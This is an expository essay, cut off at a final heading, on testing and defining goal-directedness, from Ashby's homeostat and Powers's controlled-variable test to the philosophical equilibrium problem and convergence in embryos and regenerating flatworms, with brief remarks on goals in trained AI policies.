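Feedback corrects a disturbance only if it acts against it. An autopilot keeps a plane level by moving the ailerons, the flaps that control roll, to counter any tilt. If a mechanic connects the ailerons backwards, the autopilot keeps making any small tilt worse. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described a machine that could recover from this kind of mistake.

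Ashby's *homeostat* had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. The further a magnet swung from the centre, the more current its unit sent to the other three, and this current pushed their magnets. Depending on the direction and strength of the connections, the magnets either settled at the centre or swung away faster and faster.

Each unit also had a rotary switch with 25 positions, so the four switches had 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. Ashby took the connection values for these positions from a table of random numbers. A switch stayed in place while its magnet was fairly close to the centre. If the magnet swung out to about 45 degrees, the switch began stepping through its positions and stopped only when the magnet came back.

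With one unit running, Ashby reversed a connection by hand. The magnet swung away from its central position, the switch moved, and the first new setting happened to restore stability. When he reversed the connection again, the switch went through three settings that failed before the fourth worked. With two units running, he reversed the effect of the first unit on the second. The machine settled only after its switch had reversed the effect of the second unit on the first, which cancelled his change.

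In another trial, Ashby joined two magnets with a light glass fibre so they had to move together, a complication nobody had thought of when the machine was built. The machine became unstable, then searched until it found a setting that worked. When he removed the fibre, it became unstable again, because the new setting relied on the fibre.

Ashby called a system of this kind *ultrastable* and suggested that *Stentor* might be one. If so, Russell was wrong to think that switching responses after a failure requires anything like judgement. The homeostat switches with a relay and some random numbers. But Ashby had to assume that *Stentor* contains something equivalent to the homeostat's switches, and the animal's responses come in a rough order, which random switching would not produce.

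A more demanding disturbance than a push, suggested by the homeostat, is to reverse the effect of the system's own actions, for example by swapping left and right on a robot's steering. A system with fixed feedback will then drive itself away from the target, while an ultrastable one will do so only for a time. The tester therefore has to wait, possibly for long. If a machine has 20 two-way switches and only one combination works, random search will take about a million tries on average.

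### Powers's test for the controlled variable

So far the tester has had a target in mind. William Powers, an American trained in physics and engineering, wanted a way to find out what a system was keeping steady without knowing beforehand. Yin illustrates the idea with a man carrying a sofa from a truck to his living room. The man is getting tired and the sofa is getting closer to the living room, and an observer can find out which of these he is trying to bring about by interfering with each. If someone offers to carry the sofa for him, he will probably accept, although this prevents him from getting tired. If someone starts carrying it back to the truck, he will object.

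Powers, in *Living Control Systems* (1989), developed this into the *test for the controlled variable*. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Guess a variable that the system may be controlling.
2. Disturb it.
3. Work out how far it would move if nothing opposed the disturbance.
4. Compare this with how far it really moves.
5. If it moves about as far as predicted, drop the guess and try another. If it moves much less, check that the system's own actions are responsible and that the system can sense the variable, then try to separate it from similar variables.

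A simple model shows what to look for. Let c be the variable, d the disturbance and o the system's output, measured by its effect on c. The system has a reference value r and a *gain* G, which is the strength of its response to each unit of error:

c = o + d

o = −G(c − r)

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

c = (Gr + d)/(1 + G)

Suppose G = 50, r = 0 and d = 10. Then c moves to 10/51, or about 0.196, and the output moves to −50 × 0.196, or about −9.8, which cancels about 98% of the disturbance. If the system were not controlling c, G would be 0 and c would move to 10.

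These are the values once everything has settled, and they don't show how the system gets there. If the output jumped to its full value at each step, it would go from 0 to −500, then to 24,500, and so on, swinging like the patient's hand but far more severely. Powers showed that the output must move only a fraction of the way at each step. With a gain of 50, the swings die out if the fraction is less than 2/51, or about 4%.

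The tester does not need to know the goal, r, in advance, because the test can find it approximately. If r were 3, the variable would rest at about 2.94 before the disturbance and 3.14 after it. The tester could infer from the small change that the system controls the variable, and from the resting values that r is close to 3.

In one of Powers's experiments, a volunteer moved a handle while watching four short bars on a screen. Each bar drifted up and down under its own random disturbance. The handle moved all four at once, two of them in the opposite direction to the others. Powers asked the volunteer to pick any bar and hold it steady.

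The handle affected every bar equally, so its movements alone could not show which bar the volunteer had chosen. But the chosen bar strayed only about a fifth to a tenth as far as it would have if the handle and the disturbance had been unrelated, while the other three wandered. When Powers covered the chosen bar with cardboard, the volunteer could no longer control it, and covering the others made no difference. Volunteers could also control less obvious things, such as the gap between two bars or whether three of them lay in a straight line.

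An ordinary search for causes could easily miss the controlled variable. In these experiments, the handle's position typically had a correlation above 0.99 with the disturbance, which the volunteer could not see, and below 0.1 with the bar, which the volunteer was watching. The bar hardly moved because the volunteer was controlling it so well, so someone looking for the best predictor of the handle's movements would probably have discarded the bar as irrelevant.

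Yin used the same reasoning on six hungry rats that pressed a lever for food. He raised the average number of presses needed for a pellet from 5 to 20. If the rats had kept pressing at the same rate, they would have received a quarter as much food. Instead they pressed faster, and the supply of pellets stayed fairly constant. Yin concluded that they were controlling the rate at which food arrived. If the number of presses needed kept rising, the rats would eventually be unable to maintain that rate, because a rat can only press so fast.

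The test can only confirm a variable that somebody has thought of, and it may pick out one that is closely related to the right one. The rats might have been controlling pellets per minute or calories per minute, and an experimenter would have to change the pellet size to find out which. Resistance also doesn't always come from feedback, since a stretched spring resists a pull too. Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science, tried to separate such cases by asking whether the parts of the system could vary independently. The biologist Ernst Mayr denied that feedback was the distinguishing feature of goal-directedness.

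### How people recognise goals

People seem to rely on a similar test when they ascribe goals to one another. The psychologist Fritz Heider argued in *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations* (1958) that equifinality is the mark of *personal causation*, in which somebody brings about an outcome intentionally. If you step aside, a falling rock will miss you, but a person throwing rocks at you will aim again, changing the means to pursue the same outcome.

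Heider knew that some physical systems also reach the same end from different starts. He therefore added that in personal causation the convergence comes from one part of the situation, the person, who controls the various routes to the outcome.

In 1995, György Gergely and colleagues found signs of this kind of reasoning in 12-month-old babies. They relied on babies' tendency to look longer at unexpected things than at familiar ones. The babies repeatedly watched an animation in which a small circle approached a large one by jumping over a barrier. Once the babies had lost interest, the researchers removed the barrier. In one new animation, the small circle made the same jump as before, although nothing was in its way. In the other, it went straight to the large circle.

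The straight path was the new movement, so babies who had learned only what the first movement looked like should have found it more surprising. Instead, the babies in the study looked longer at the old jump. They seem to have expected the circle to reach the same end by a more direct route once the way was clear.

Another possible explanation was that babies just like watching jumps. To check this, the researchers showed another group a circle that jumped from the beginning even though the barrier was not in its way. These babies then saw the same two test animations and did not look longer at the jump. The difference between the groups suggests that the barrier had made the jump look like a means to an end. Looking times can't show how rich the babies' idea of a goal was, and the babies may have expected efficient movement without thinking that the circle wanted anything.

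They would have been right not to think so, because the circle was only a picture following a path the researchers had drawn. It appeared to get round an obstacle but had no way of detecting one.

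## How to tell a goal from an equilibrium, and Mayr's teleonomy

The marble in the bowl passes both halves of the equifinality test. So does a damped pendulum, which friction brings to rest at the bottom of its arc even if gusts of wind disturb it. Neither seems to have a goal. The philosopher Mark Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good* (1992), calls the search for a condition that excludes such cases the *equilibrium problem*.

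Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help. Suppose the marble sits in thick oil, so that it creeps to the bottom instead of swinging past it, and call its distance from the bottom x. In a smoothly curved bowl, its speed is roughly proportional to that distance:

dx/dt = −kx

Now take a well-insulated room with a thermostat that heats or cools in proportion to the error, and let y be the gap between the temperature and the setting:

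dy/dt = −ky

If k is 0.1 per minute in both cases, each system loses about 63% of its error in ten minutes, from any starting point and after any push. A tester who saw only the two graphs could not tell which came from the thermostat.

Returning to a steady state doesn't rule out a goal either. The standard example is the blood of mammals, which stays at about 90% water. When an animal drinks, its kidneys remove water faster, and when it sweats, its muscles release more water into the blood. The philosopher Ernest Nagel, like most people who wrote about the problem, thought this system was goal-directed and the marble wasn't.

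One way out is to accept that the marble has a goal after all. Nagel objected that nearly every process would then have one, and the term would no longer distinguish anything. Bedau adds that a faulty system would be directed at whatever state its fault produced, so a thermostat that wrongly held a house at 10 degrees would have 10 degrees as its goal. (Someone who only wanted to predict the temperature might not mind this.)

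Another way to tell a goal from an equilibrium is to say that a system has a goal only if people take an interest in where it ends up. Bedau replies that there are surely undiscovered species whose goals interest nobody, and that caring where a marble ends up does not give it a goal.

### Nagel's independent variables

Nagel answered that the marble is too simple. Following Sommerhoff, he required the variables that govern a goal-directed system to be independent, meaning that the value of one at a given moment is compatible, within limits, with any value of the others. Patrick Suppes called this requirement reasonable in a 1980 review of Nagel's *Teleology Revisited*, but Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, calls it "somewhat obscure". Nagel did not make clear which variables he meant, so Bedau tried six readings, labelled S1 to S6.

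S1 requires only that at least two independent variables govern the system. This excludes an idealised pendulum, which depends on gravity alone. But Bedau imagines a *rubber pendulum*, whose bob hangs from a rubber band that changes length with temperature. Temperature varies independently of gravity, so this pendulum satisfies S1. So does a *balloon pendulum*, which hangs from a balloon that drifts up and down, slightly changing the pull of gravity on the bob. Most real pendulums have complications like these, so S1 excludes very few real systems.

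But temperature and altitude don't bring the bob back to the centre, so S2 requires two independent *restoring* forces. The kidneys and muscles provide these for the blood. In reply, Bedau gives the pendulum a steel bob and puts a magnet underneath. Gravity and magnetism now both pull the bob back, but this *magnetic pendulum* seems no more purposeful than an ordinary one. S3 further requires the restoring forces to be coordinated. That excludes the magnetic pendulum, but also the blood, because the kidneys and muscles respond to the blood and not to each other.

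S4 requires whatever deflects the system to be independent of whatever restores it. A pendulum fails this test because a larger displacement produces a stronger pull back. Unfortunately, a healthy animal fails too, because its kidneys must respond to how much it has drunk to keep its blood at 90% water.

Nagel revised his position to S5 after criticism from the philosopher Andrew Woodfield. S5 requires deflection and restoration to be independent except for the link that the system itself creates. Nagel's example was the Watt governor, a pair of weighted arms that a steam engine spins. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and reduce the supply of steam. If someone disconnects the governor, any spread of the arms is compatible with any engine speed, so the link between them depends on how the machine is built as well as on the laws of nature.

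Bedau answers that the marble's return also depends on how the system is put together. If someone shatters the bowl or slices off its sides, nothing counteracts a push any more.

The two cases are not quite parallel, because a disconnected governor still has arms that can spread, while a shattered bowl leaves no restoring part. Nagel could have insisted on this difference, but it would not have helped him with a weight held in place by springs. An unhooked spring can be stretched by any amount wherever the weight is, but once it is hooked up again, its stretch depends on the weight's position. This arrangement meets even the stricter version of S5, yet few people would say the weight has a goal.

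Under S6, which Bedau takes from Robert Van Gulick, the causal link between deflection and restoration must not be simple and direct. A guided missile and a woodpecker hunting for grubs both meet this condition. Bedau's counterexample is an absurd pendulum that hangs from a second pendulum and has a steel bob on a rubber band, a balloon, and an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall. The length of the rubber band depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The causal links are very indirect, but the pendulum still seems to have no goal.

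Bedau concludes that no condition of this sort will work, because adding parts to a pendulum never turns it into something with a goal. But none of his pendulums has a part that measures the bob's position and compares it with a reference. If an engineer added a camera and a motor that drove the bob towards the centre, the pendulum would work like a crude version of the homing torpedo, which many people call goal-directed.

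A tester could detect this difference by making the sensor give a false reading. A candle held near the thermostat makes the room colder than the setting, whereas the marble has no sensor. Bedau says his conclusion also applies to accounts based on feedback, but his pendulums don't show this.

Nagel's account also excludes too much. According to Lee and McShea, the philosopher Douglas Ehring objected in 1984 that it cannot account for impossible goals, because it requires a system to be able to find a combination of variables that achieves the goal. For centuries people tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a compass and straightedge. Their efforts were directed at a goal even though no series of steps could have achieved it.

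Ehring also described a bird of prey that systematically misses its target and wounds animals instead of killing them. Tugby points out that the bird behaves as though its goal were to wound. A tester could put an injured animal within easy reach, and if the bird killed it, killing would be the better guess at its goal. The test works because the bird's goal is possible and the bird is just bad at reaching it. With the square and the circle, there is no easier version in which the person would succeed.

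### Mayr's program

The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr complained that philosophers tried to solve the problem with logic and physics while ignoring biology. His solution used the word "teleonomic", which the biologist Colin Pittendrigh had proposed in 1958 so that biologists could describe a system as end-directed without implying that the end helped cause what happened. Pittendrigh believed he had invented the word, but *Teleonomy* (Hennig, 2011) traces it to the psychologist Floyd Allport, who used it in 1937 to describe what a person is habitually trying to do.

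Mayr (1961) restricted the term "teleonomic" to systems that run on a program, or "a code of information". He discussed a warbler that left his summer place in New Hampshire on the night of 25 August. Shortening days had made the bird ready to migrate, and a cold air mass had arrived that day. A screech owl nesting nearby experienced the same conditions but stayed, because it lacked the genetic constitution that made the warbler respond to them.

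Mayr (1974), in *Teleological and Teleonomic, a New Analysis*, introduced the term *teleomatic* for processes that reach an end state simply by following physical law. A rock dropped into a well comes to rest at the bottom, and red-hot iron cools to the temperature of its surroundings. Such processes, including the marble's descent, have an endpoint but no goal. A *teleonomic* process, by contrast, owes its goal-directedness to the operation of a program.

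In *The Idea of Teleology*, Mayr (1992) defined a program as coded or prearranged information that controls a process and leads it toward a goal. The program must be material and must exist before the process begins. The goal is therefore already encoded when the behaviour starts, so it can affect the behaviour without any influence from the future.

Some programs are *closed*, with complete instructions in the genes. For example, a young cowbird grows up in another species' nest and then seeks out other cowbirds, though it has never seen one. Other programs are *open* and leave room for experience. A newly hatched goose inherits the tendency to follow a parent, but it treats the first moving thing it can follow as that parent. Mayr also recognised *somatic* programs, which form in the body during development, such as the program for courtship display in a male turkey's nervous system.

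Mayr argued that the mechanism that initiates the pursuit of a goal is what makes a process goal-directed, and that feedback only makes the pursuit more precise (reproduced in Junger, 1993, *A Selection of Passages from Ernst Mayr*). He wrote that the person who sets a thermostat determines the temperature of the house, and the naval officer who releases a torpedo determines which ship it will be shot at.

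The frog that strikes at a fly supports Mayr's definition, because it has a goal but cannot correct its strike on the way. His own examples support it less well, because in them the source of the goal is a person outside the machine, whereas in his definition it is a program that controls the process. If the officer is the source of the torpedo's goal, then by the same reasoning natural selection is the source of the warbler's, but Mayr insisted that natural selection has no goals.

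Under Mayr's definition, a system can also have a goal without converging on it. The delivery robot with its stored lists of moves seems to have a program, even though one push sends it into a wall. Mayr said that biological programs must allow for disturbances and that embryos have many devices for correcting them, but he treated these devices as helping to carry out the program. The equifinality test therefore mostly measures something he considered secondary.

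### Whether anyone can find the program

A tester can use Mayr's condition only if they can tell which systems have programs. Mayr wrote that we infer a program's existence from its effects on behaviour. This is circular if the tester needs to know that a program exists to decide whether the behaviour is goal-directed.

Nagel objected to Mayr's definition on the grounds that people attribute goals without inspecting any program, and Suppes agreed. Okasha thinks this objection confuses how we can tell that a process is goal-directed with what makes it so. That is a good defence of the definition, since people could recognise gold long before anyone knew what made it gold. But it is little help in doubtful cases, where the difficulty is telling whether the process is goal-directed.

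Hennig finds Mayr's definition of a program nearly empty, because it amounts to little more than "whatever makes teleonomic processes end-directed." He also objects that Mayr built an explanation into a term that Pittendrigh had meant only for description. If a teleonomic process is by definition directed by a program, nobody can investigate whether programs direct teleonomic processes.

An investigator could look for the code in Mayr's definition without knowing the goal, by searching for a stored component that other machinery reads and that someone can replace without changing the machinery. For example, if two identical computers exchange disks, they also exchange behaviour. A bowl has no such component, because its shape acts on the marble directly, with nothing reading it. But code can also control a process that has no goal, such as a screensaver that draws random shapes. Mayr's definition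 covers only code that leads a process toward a goal, so finding code does not settle whether the process has one.

Mayr's reply to another of Nagel's objections has the same weakness. Nagel had argued that the knee-jerk reflex is programmed but not goal-directed. Mayr answered that some reflexes do have goals, such as the blink that protects the eye, while the knee jerk seems to be an irrelevant property of certain nerves, like the sound a heart makes. But both reflexes depend on how the nerves are wired, so Mayr distinguished them by their usefulness to the animal, not by whether they are programmed.

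The weights of a trained neural network (the numbers that training adjusts) would count as a program by most of Mayr's criteria. They are physically stored, they exist before an episode begins, and they control what the policy does. Loading different weights onto the same hardware can change the behaviour. Mayr held that a program's origin is irrelevant to its definition and that learning can supply part of one, so it doesn't matter that the weights came from training. In 1961 he explicitly included programmed computers.

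In 1974 Mayr extended "teleonomic" to artefacts such as loaded dice, but by 1992 he thought human artefacts were only analogous to truly teleonomic systems. He also wrote that each program is the result of natural selection, which is hard to reconcile with his view that a program's origin doesn't matter.

Even on the generous reading, calling the weights a program would tell us little. An untrained network also has weights, set at random, and they control its behaviour just as fully. Such a policy might always move left and so end up against the left-hand wall of an open grid, wherever in a row it began. To count only the trained network as teleonomic, a tester would need to show that its weights lead it toward a goal. Mayr said that a program contains a blueprint of the goal and instructions for using it, but his definition gives no way to recognise the blueprint among millions of numbers.

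### Ends that benefit something

Bedau thought the marble has no goal because its reaching the bottom need not benefit anything. A woodpecker, by contrast, benefits from finding grubs, and the people who use a steam engine benefit when it runs at a steady speed.

To support this, Bedau left the marble and bowl as they were and changed what depended on them. In one case, an animal keeps its balance with the help of an organ made of a marble-like object in a bowl-like one. In another, people put a marble and bowl on a surface to measure how stable it is. In both cases the marble moves exactly as before, but it is now part of a goal-directed system. Bedau denied that the extra complexity makes these systems goal-directed, since a solar system full of moons and rings could contain a simple equilibrium system and still have no goal.

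Bedau used "good for" to mean good for something that has interests of its own. A plant and the vortex in a draining bath both need water to persist, but only the plant can be better or worse off. He proposed benefit as a necessary but not sufficient condition. He also allowed for mistakes, since it may be enough that somebody believed or intended the result to be valuable.

The marble organ is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the animal already had goals and the marble became part of how it pursued them. The example shows that a marble can serve a goal, but not that benefit determines whether something has a goal.

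Other systems seem to have goals that benefit nobody, such as Rosenblueth and Wiener's weapon that kills the wrong people. The weapon would correct its course toward the victims even if nobody wanted their deaths or benefited from them.

A trained policy that heads for the corner of a maze instead of the goal square its designer intended may be in the same position. Unless the policy has interests of its own, reaching the corner is good for nobody, so Bedau's condition implies that the corner is not its goal. This is a poor result for developers looking for unintended goals. A defender of Bedau could say that the policy merely behaves as if it had a goal, but someone trying to predict where it will go would still have to treat it as if it had one.

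### Ends that were selected for

Philosophers of biology often define goals by past benefit instead, so that an effect is a process's goal if natural selection preserved processes of that kind because they had that effect. Ayala's *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology* (1970) holds that natural selection is a mechanistic process that accounts for the end-directed structures and processes of living things. Tugby gives the example of a heart, whose goal on this view is to beat, since hearts were replicated because they beat.

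Requiring a history of selection excludes the marble, because marbles don't reproduce and so can't have been selected for rolling to the bottom of a bowl. It also handles Ehring's bird. If the bird's ancestors survived by killing prey, then killing is its goal, however often it misses.

However, a historical account can treat two identical systems differently. Suppose a factory builds one homing torpedo and a freak accident assembles another, alike in every part. Both would chase a ship equally well. If only selection or design can give a system a goal, the accidental torpedo has none, and no experiment could detect the difference. Tugby notes that theorists in Nagel's tradition avoid this result by treating goal-directedness as a "here-and-now" property of a system's organisation. For them, history explains how a system became goal-directed, but its present organisation is what makes it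 goal-directed.

The effect that selection favoured may also differ from the state on which behaviour converges. Okasha discusses an example from the philosopher Larry Wright, in which freshwater plankton move up and down each day as the light changes. Experiments with artificial light show that they are keeping the light around them roughly constant, but the survival benefit probably comes from something else. Wright thought it was a steady supply of oxygen, while Okasha thinks it is more likely to be something like avoiding predators. An experimenter with a lamp could presumably lead the plankton to a depth where there were predators, whereas someone who knew only the evolutionary history would expect them to stay away.

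Okasha also notes that selection often fails to single out one effect. If a behaviour has one effect, which causes another that helps the animal survive, both effects contribute to its survival, and choosing between them is partly a matter of convention.

Training a policy resembles selection, and its history can be just as ambiguous. For the policy trained in mazes where the goal square was always in the same corner, a complete training record would fit equally well with selection for reaching the square and selection for reaching the corner. It would also fit with selection for getting reward.

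### McShea's directing field

The biologist Daniel McShea holds that what directs a goal-directed entity lies outside it. As Lee and McShea summarise his view, the entity moves within a larger *field*, made up of all the external conditions that guide it. For a bacterium swimming toward food, the field is the changing concentration of chemicals from the food. For someone feeling along a wall for a light switch in the dark, it is the shape of the wall.

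The field explains both persistence and plasticity. If a current carries the bacterium off course, the chemicals at its new position can still guide it back. Because the chemicals spread across the dish, they can guide it from almost any starting point. McShea presented the field as a structure shared by at least the vast majority of goal-directed systems, but he was not trying to give necessary and sufficient conditions for goal-directedness.

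The marble seems to fit the description, because the bowl surrounds it and, together with gravity, directs it to the bottom from anywhere inside the rim. So the field does not solve the equilibrium problem, but it does suggest what an experimenter should change. If the bacterium follows the chemicals, moving the food should make it turn, and spreading the chemicals evenly should leave it without a direction.

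The field can't be the whole explanation, though. A bacterium that can't detect the food will wander in the same field that guides its neighbour. Lee and McShea mention a student who stops to greet a friend and then carries on to her lecture. The paths across the campus guide her, but they also lead to the library, so something about the student must determine which building she goes to.

These proposals call for different kinds of evidence:

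| Proposed condition | What a tester would have to examine |
|---|---|
| Independent variables (Nagel) | Structure: which parts vary freely, and what happens when someone disconnects them |
| A program (Mayr) | Structure: whether stored code controls the process and leads it toward a goal |
| Benefit (Bedau) | Value: what has interests, and whether the end state serves them |
| Selection | History: which past effects led to the process being copied |
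| A directing field (McShea) | Surroundings: how behaviour changes when someone alters them |

Only McShea's criterion can be checked from outside, by changing conditions and watching what happens, and it does not exclude the marble. Unlike someone testing an embryo, an AI developer can keep a full record of the training and read every weight. All the evidence about a trained policy's structure and history may therefore be available, but it is difficult to interpret.

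### A matter of degree

The equilibrium problem is hardest for people who want a sharp line between woodpeckers and marbles. Lee and McShea treat goal-directedness as a continuum, so a marble can have a little of it without being on a par with a woodpecker. This answers Nagel's worry that the term would no longer distinguish anything if it applied to marbles too. The AI researcher Alex Flint similarly defines optimizing systems in a way that includes a ball in a valley.

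Whether the marble ranks low on the scale depends on what the scale measures. If it measures how directly something heads for its target, the marble in oil scores extremely high, because it goes straight to the bottom every time, while a bacterium takes a winding path to its food. Lee and McShea's scores can't show that the marble has less of a goal, because they are meant only for systems already agreed to have one.

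Ranking systems by the variety of obstacles they can overcome gives a more plausible order. A low ridge glued across one side of the bowl stops a marble creeping down that side, because the marble would have to go uphill before it could go down. A dog whose way to its water is blocked can walk away from the water to get round the obstacle. A tester who has chosen a target and a range of obstacles can see this difference from behaviour alone.

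Bedau would object that having a goal differs in kind from merely seeming to have one, and that added complexity can't produce this difference. His pendulums support the objection if the scale measures complexity. They are much less of a problem for a scale that measures the ability to get past obstacles, because the rubber band, the waterfall and the traffic on the bridge don't help the bob get past anything. A block of wood in its path would stop the most elaborate pendulum as easily as the simplest.

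The drawback of this scale is that some textbook examples of goal-directed machines score poorly. A thermostat works in a wide range of weather, but it has only one or two ways of responding. If someone leaves a window open in winter and the heater can't keep up, the thermostat keeps the heater running and the room stays cold, whereas a person would close the window.

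## How embryos and regenerating animals reach the same form

In 1942 the British embryologist Conrad Waddington gave the convergence of embryos its modern name, *canalization*. He meant that development tends to reach one definite result despite small differences in genes or surroundings. He later drew development as a ball rolling down a hillside with branching valleys, each leading to a different tissue. A ball pushed up the side of its valley rolls back to the floor, and steeper sides can withstand a harder push. The ball rejoins the floor further down than where it left, so the path is stable rather than any single state.

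Waddington also showed that selective breeding can change the form that development reaches. He heated fly pupae for four hours, and some of the adults lacked a small cross-vein in the wing. He bred from those flies and repeated the heating and selection with each generation. After 14 generations, a few flies lacked the vein without any heat, because selection had changed the genes in the population.

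Comparing development to a ball rolling down a hillside describes convergence but doesn't explain how development returns to its course after a disturbance. Biologists now know much of the mechanism for the back-to-belly pattern of a frog embryo.

### How half a frog embryo keeps its proportions

If an experimenter cuts a frog embryo in two while it is still a hollow ball of cells, the half that would have made the back becomes a small, well-proportioned tadpole, with a belly as well as a back. The other half becomes a lump of belly tissue with no brain or backbone. Only the back half contains the *Spemann organiser*, a small group of cells whose signals pattern the tissue around them. As in Hörstadius's sea urchin experiments, the direction of the cut determines which pieces can recover.

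The main signals along this axis are the BMPs (bone morphogenetic proteins). Cells that receive a lot of BMP signal form belly structures, and cells that receive little form the back and nervous system. The organiser secretes a protein called Chordin, which binds to BMPs and blocks them, so the signal is weak near the organiser and strong on the far side.

The back half has lost the belly side, which makes most of the BMP4, so it needs another source. Bruno Reversade and Edward De Robertis found one in 2005, a BMP-like protein called ADMP that the organiser itself makes. *ADMP controls the size of Spemann's organizer* describes ADMP as a puzzling part of the network because it seems to be in the wrong place. The ADMP gene is active when BMP signalling is low. When Reversade and De Robertis depleted the belly BMPs, ADMP production rose and made up for the loss. When they depleted ADMP as well,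 the embryo could no longer adjust, and its whole outer layer turned into nervous tissue.

The organiser makes ADMP at the back, but ADMP has to act at the belly. The usual explanation is *shuttling*, which *Chordin-mediated BMP shuttling patterns the secondary body axis in a cnidarian* describes. Chordin binds a BMP molecule and the pair drifts away. The enzyme Tolloid then cuts the Chordin, which frees the BMP. Near the organiser, the freed BMP soon meets another Chordin molecule. Further away, where Chordin is scarce, it is more likely to reach a cell's receptors.

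In 2008 Danny Ben-Zvi and colleagues showed mathematically that shuttling, together with the feedback on ADMP, makes the pattern fit the size of the embryo. A simplified version shows why. Let x be the distance from the middle of the belly and L the length of the axis, with the organiser at x = L. Suppose that, except very close to the belly, the signal falls with the square of the distance, which is roughly what models of shuttling predict:

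B(x) = A/x²

The organiser makes ADMP, which raises A, until the signal at its own position reaches a threshold T. At that point A/L² = T, so A = TL² and

B(x) = T(L/x)²

The signal now depends only on x/L, the position as a fraction of the whole axis. Take T = 1. In an embryo with L = 8, A settles at 64, and the signal equals 4 at x = 4, halfway along. In an embryo with L = 4, A settles at 16, and the signal equals 4 at x = 2, again halfway. If A had stayed at 64 in the small embryo, the signal would have been at least 4 everywhere, so cells that need a signal below 4 to form a back could not have formed one.

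The feedback would not be enough if the gradient had a different shape. If the signal fell exponentially, by a fixed fraction per micrometre, the same threshold at the organiser would make the back as wide in a small embryo as in a large one.

Several experiments support shuttling. *A deuterostome origin of the Spemann organiser* describes echinoderm embryos, from the group that includes Driesch's sea urchins, in which researchers had created BMP sources on two opposite sides. The signal was strongest midway between the sources, as expected if BMP is shuttled but not if it acts mainly where cells make it. In *Reconstitution of morphogen shuttling circuits* (2023), researchers rebuilt the system in cultured cells and found that Chordin, one helper protein and a Tolloid-like enzyme were enough to carry BMP away from its source.

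Inomata and colleagues reported in 2013 that scaling in frogs also depends on Sizzled, a belly-side protein that protects Chordin from being cut. Less Sizzled builds up in a smaller embryo, so Chordin breaks down faster and doesn't spread too far. In zebrafish, measurements by Pomreinke and colleagues (2017) did not support shuttling. Different species may therefore produce similar gradients in different ways.

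The ADMP loop is negative feedback with a reference value, T, which is a level of BMP signal in one small region, but nothing in the loop represents a tadpole. Powers's test would probably identify the local BMP level as the controlled variable and the tadpole's proportions as a consequence of it.

### Tadpoles with displaced faces

Laura Vandenberg, Dany Adams and Michael Levin (2012) tested whether a later stage of development can correct its own errors. In frog embryos, they interfered with a pump that moves hydrogen ions out of cells, which altered the voltage across cell membranes and the activity of some genes. Many of the tadpoles had misshapen or misplaced facial structures. The researchers followed them for several months, marked the positions of these structures and compared them statistically with those in normal tadpoles.

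The jaws and the branchial arches, which support the gills, moved toward their normal shapes and positions. They moved differently than in undisturbed tadpoles, so they were not repeating their usual movements from unusual starting places.

The jaws and branchial arches showed evidence of correction, but some other facial defects remained. *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles* (2025) examines defects that do not correct themselves, and notes that it was still unclear how a tadpole detects that something is out of place. The tadpole may not need a special detector. The facial cartilage of undisturbed tadpoles also becomes less variable before metamorphosis, so the correction may be an ordinary part of growth that works from unusual starting points too.

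Vandenberg and colleagues suggested that each structure measures its position relative to its neighbours. An experimenter could test this by displacing both the jaw and one of its neighbours. If the suggestion is right, the jaw should settle at its usual distance from the displaced neighbour rather than at its usual place in the head.

### Newts with giant cells

In the 1940s Gerhard Fankhauser, an embryologist at Princeton, studied newts with unusual numbers of chromosomes, some of which he produced by chilling newly laid eggs. A normal newt of the species he used has two sets of 11 chromosomes in each cell. His larvae had anywhere from one set to five. A cell's volume is roughly proportional to its number of sets, so a cell with five sets has about two and a half times the normal volume.

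The larvae and their kidney tubules were nevertheless about normal size, because they contained fewer cells. A newt with five sets of chromosomes would need only about 40 cells to make a stretch of tubule wall that normally takes 100. Levin stresses in *Bioelectric networks* (2023) that when the cells became really huge, a single cell bent round on itself to enclose the channel, which is normally enclosed by a ring of several cells.

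The result shows that the number of cells doesn't determine a tubule's size. It is weaker evidence that the tissue has the finished tubule as a goal. How far a diffusing signal spreads doesn't depend on how many cells lie in its path, so a gradient could fix the width of a tissue whatever the size of its cells. It is less obvious how a gradient would make a single cell curl into a tube.

### Flatworms that keep growing two heads

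Planarian flatworms are among the most thoroughly tested examples of equifinality in biology. *Modeling Planarian Regeneration* notes that biologists have documented almost every conceivable way of cutting them, and that most cuts still result in a complete worm.

Néstor Oviedo and colleagues in Levin's laboratory changed this outcome in 2010, as Rorot (2026) recounts in *Looking for keys in model organisms*. They cut off the tail and part of the body, then briefly put the worms in water containing octanol, which blocks *gap junctions*, the channels through which neighbouring cells exchange ions and small molecules. The worms then regenerated in ordinary water, where many grew a second head in place of the tail and some grew a third. Cutting the nerve cords as well disrupted the head-to-tail pattern further.

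When the researchers later cut two-headed worms in plain water, the pieces grew two heads again. The blocker had left their tissues long before, according to *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration*. Fallon Durant and colleagues (2017) found that about a quarter of their treated fragments grew two heads, while most of the others looked like normal worms. When they cut the normal-looking worms in plain water, about a quarter of those pieces also grew two heads. The treatment had changed how these worms would regenerate without visibly changing their bodies.

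Leftover octanol is unlikely to explain the effect. *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* reports that the drug is undetectable after the worms spend a few hours in clean water, and that it does not alter their genetic sequence. The effect does not seem specific to octanol either. *Innexins* reports that researchers also produced two-headed worms by reducing the activity of gap-junction genes.

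This is *retargeting*: a change in which end state a system converges on that leaves its ability to converge intact. The two-headed worms had not lost the power to regenerate. They rebuilt a complete body after each cut, but a different body from before. Waddington needed 14 generations of selection to shift the outcome in his flies, whereas here one brief treatment did it within a single animal and with the same genome. The genome alone therefore can't specify which form the worm rebuilds. Something else must carry the difference from one cut to the next. (AI researchers have tried to retarget trained agents in a similar way.)

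A change in form can last for weeks without being retargeting. In a different flatworm, *Girardia dorotocephala*, the same drug produced heads shaped like those of other species, but over several weeks the intact worms remodelled these heads back to the usual shape. An experimenter who looked only at the newly grown heads would have wrongly concluded that the target had changed.

### Levin's claim

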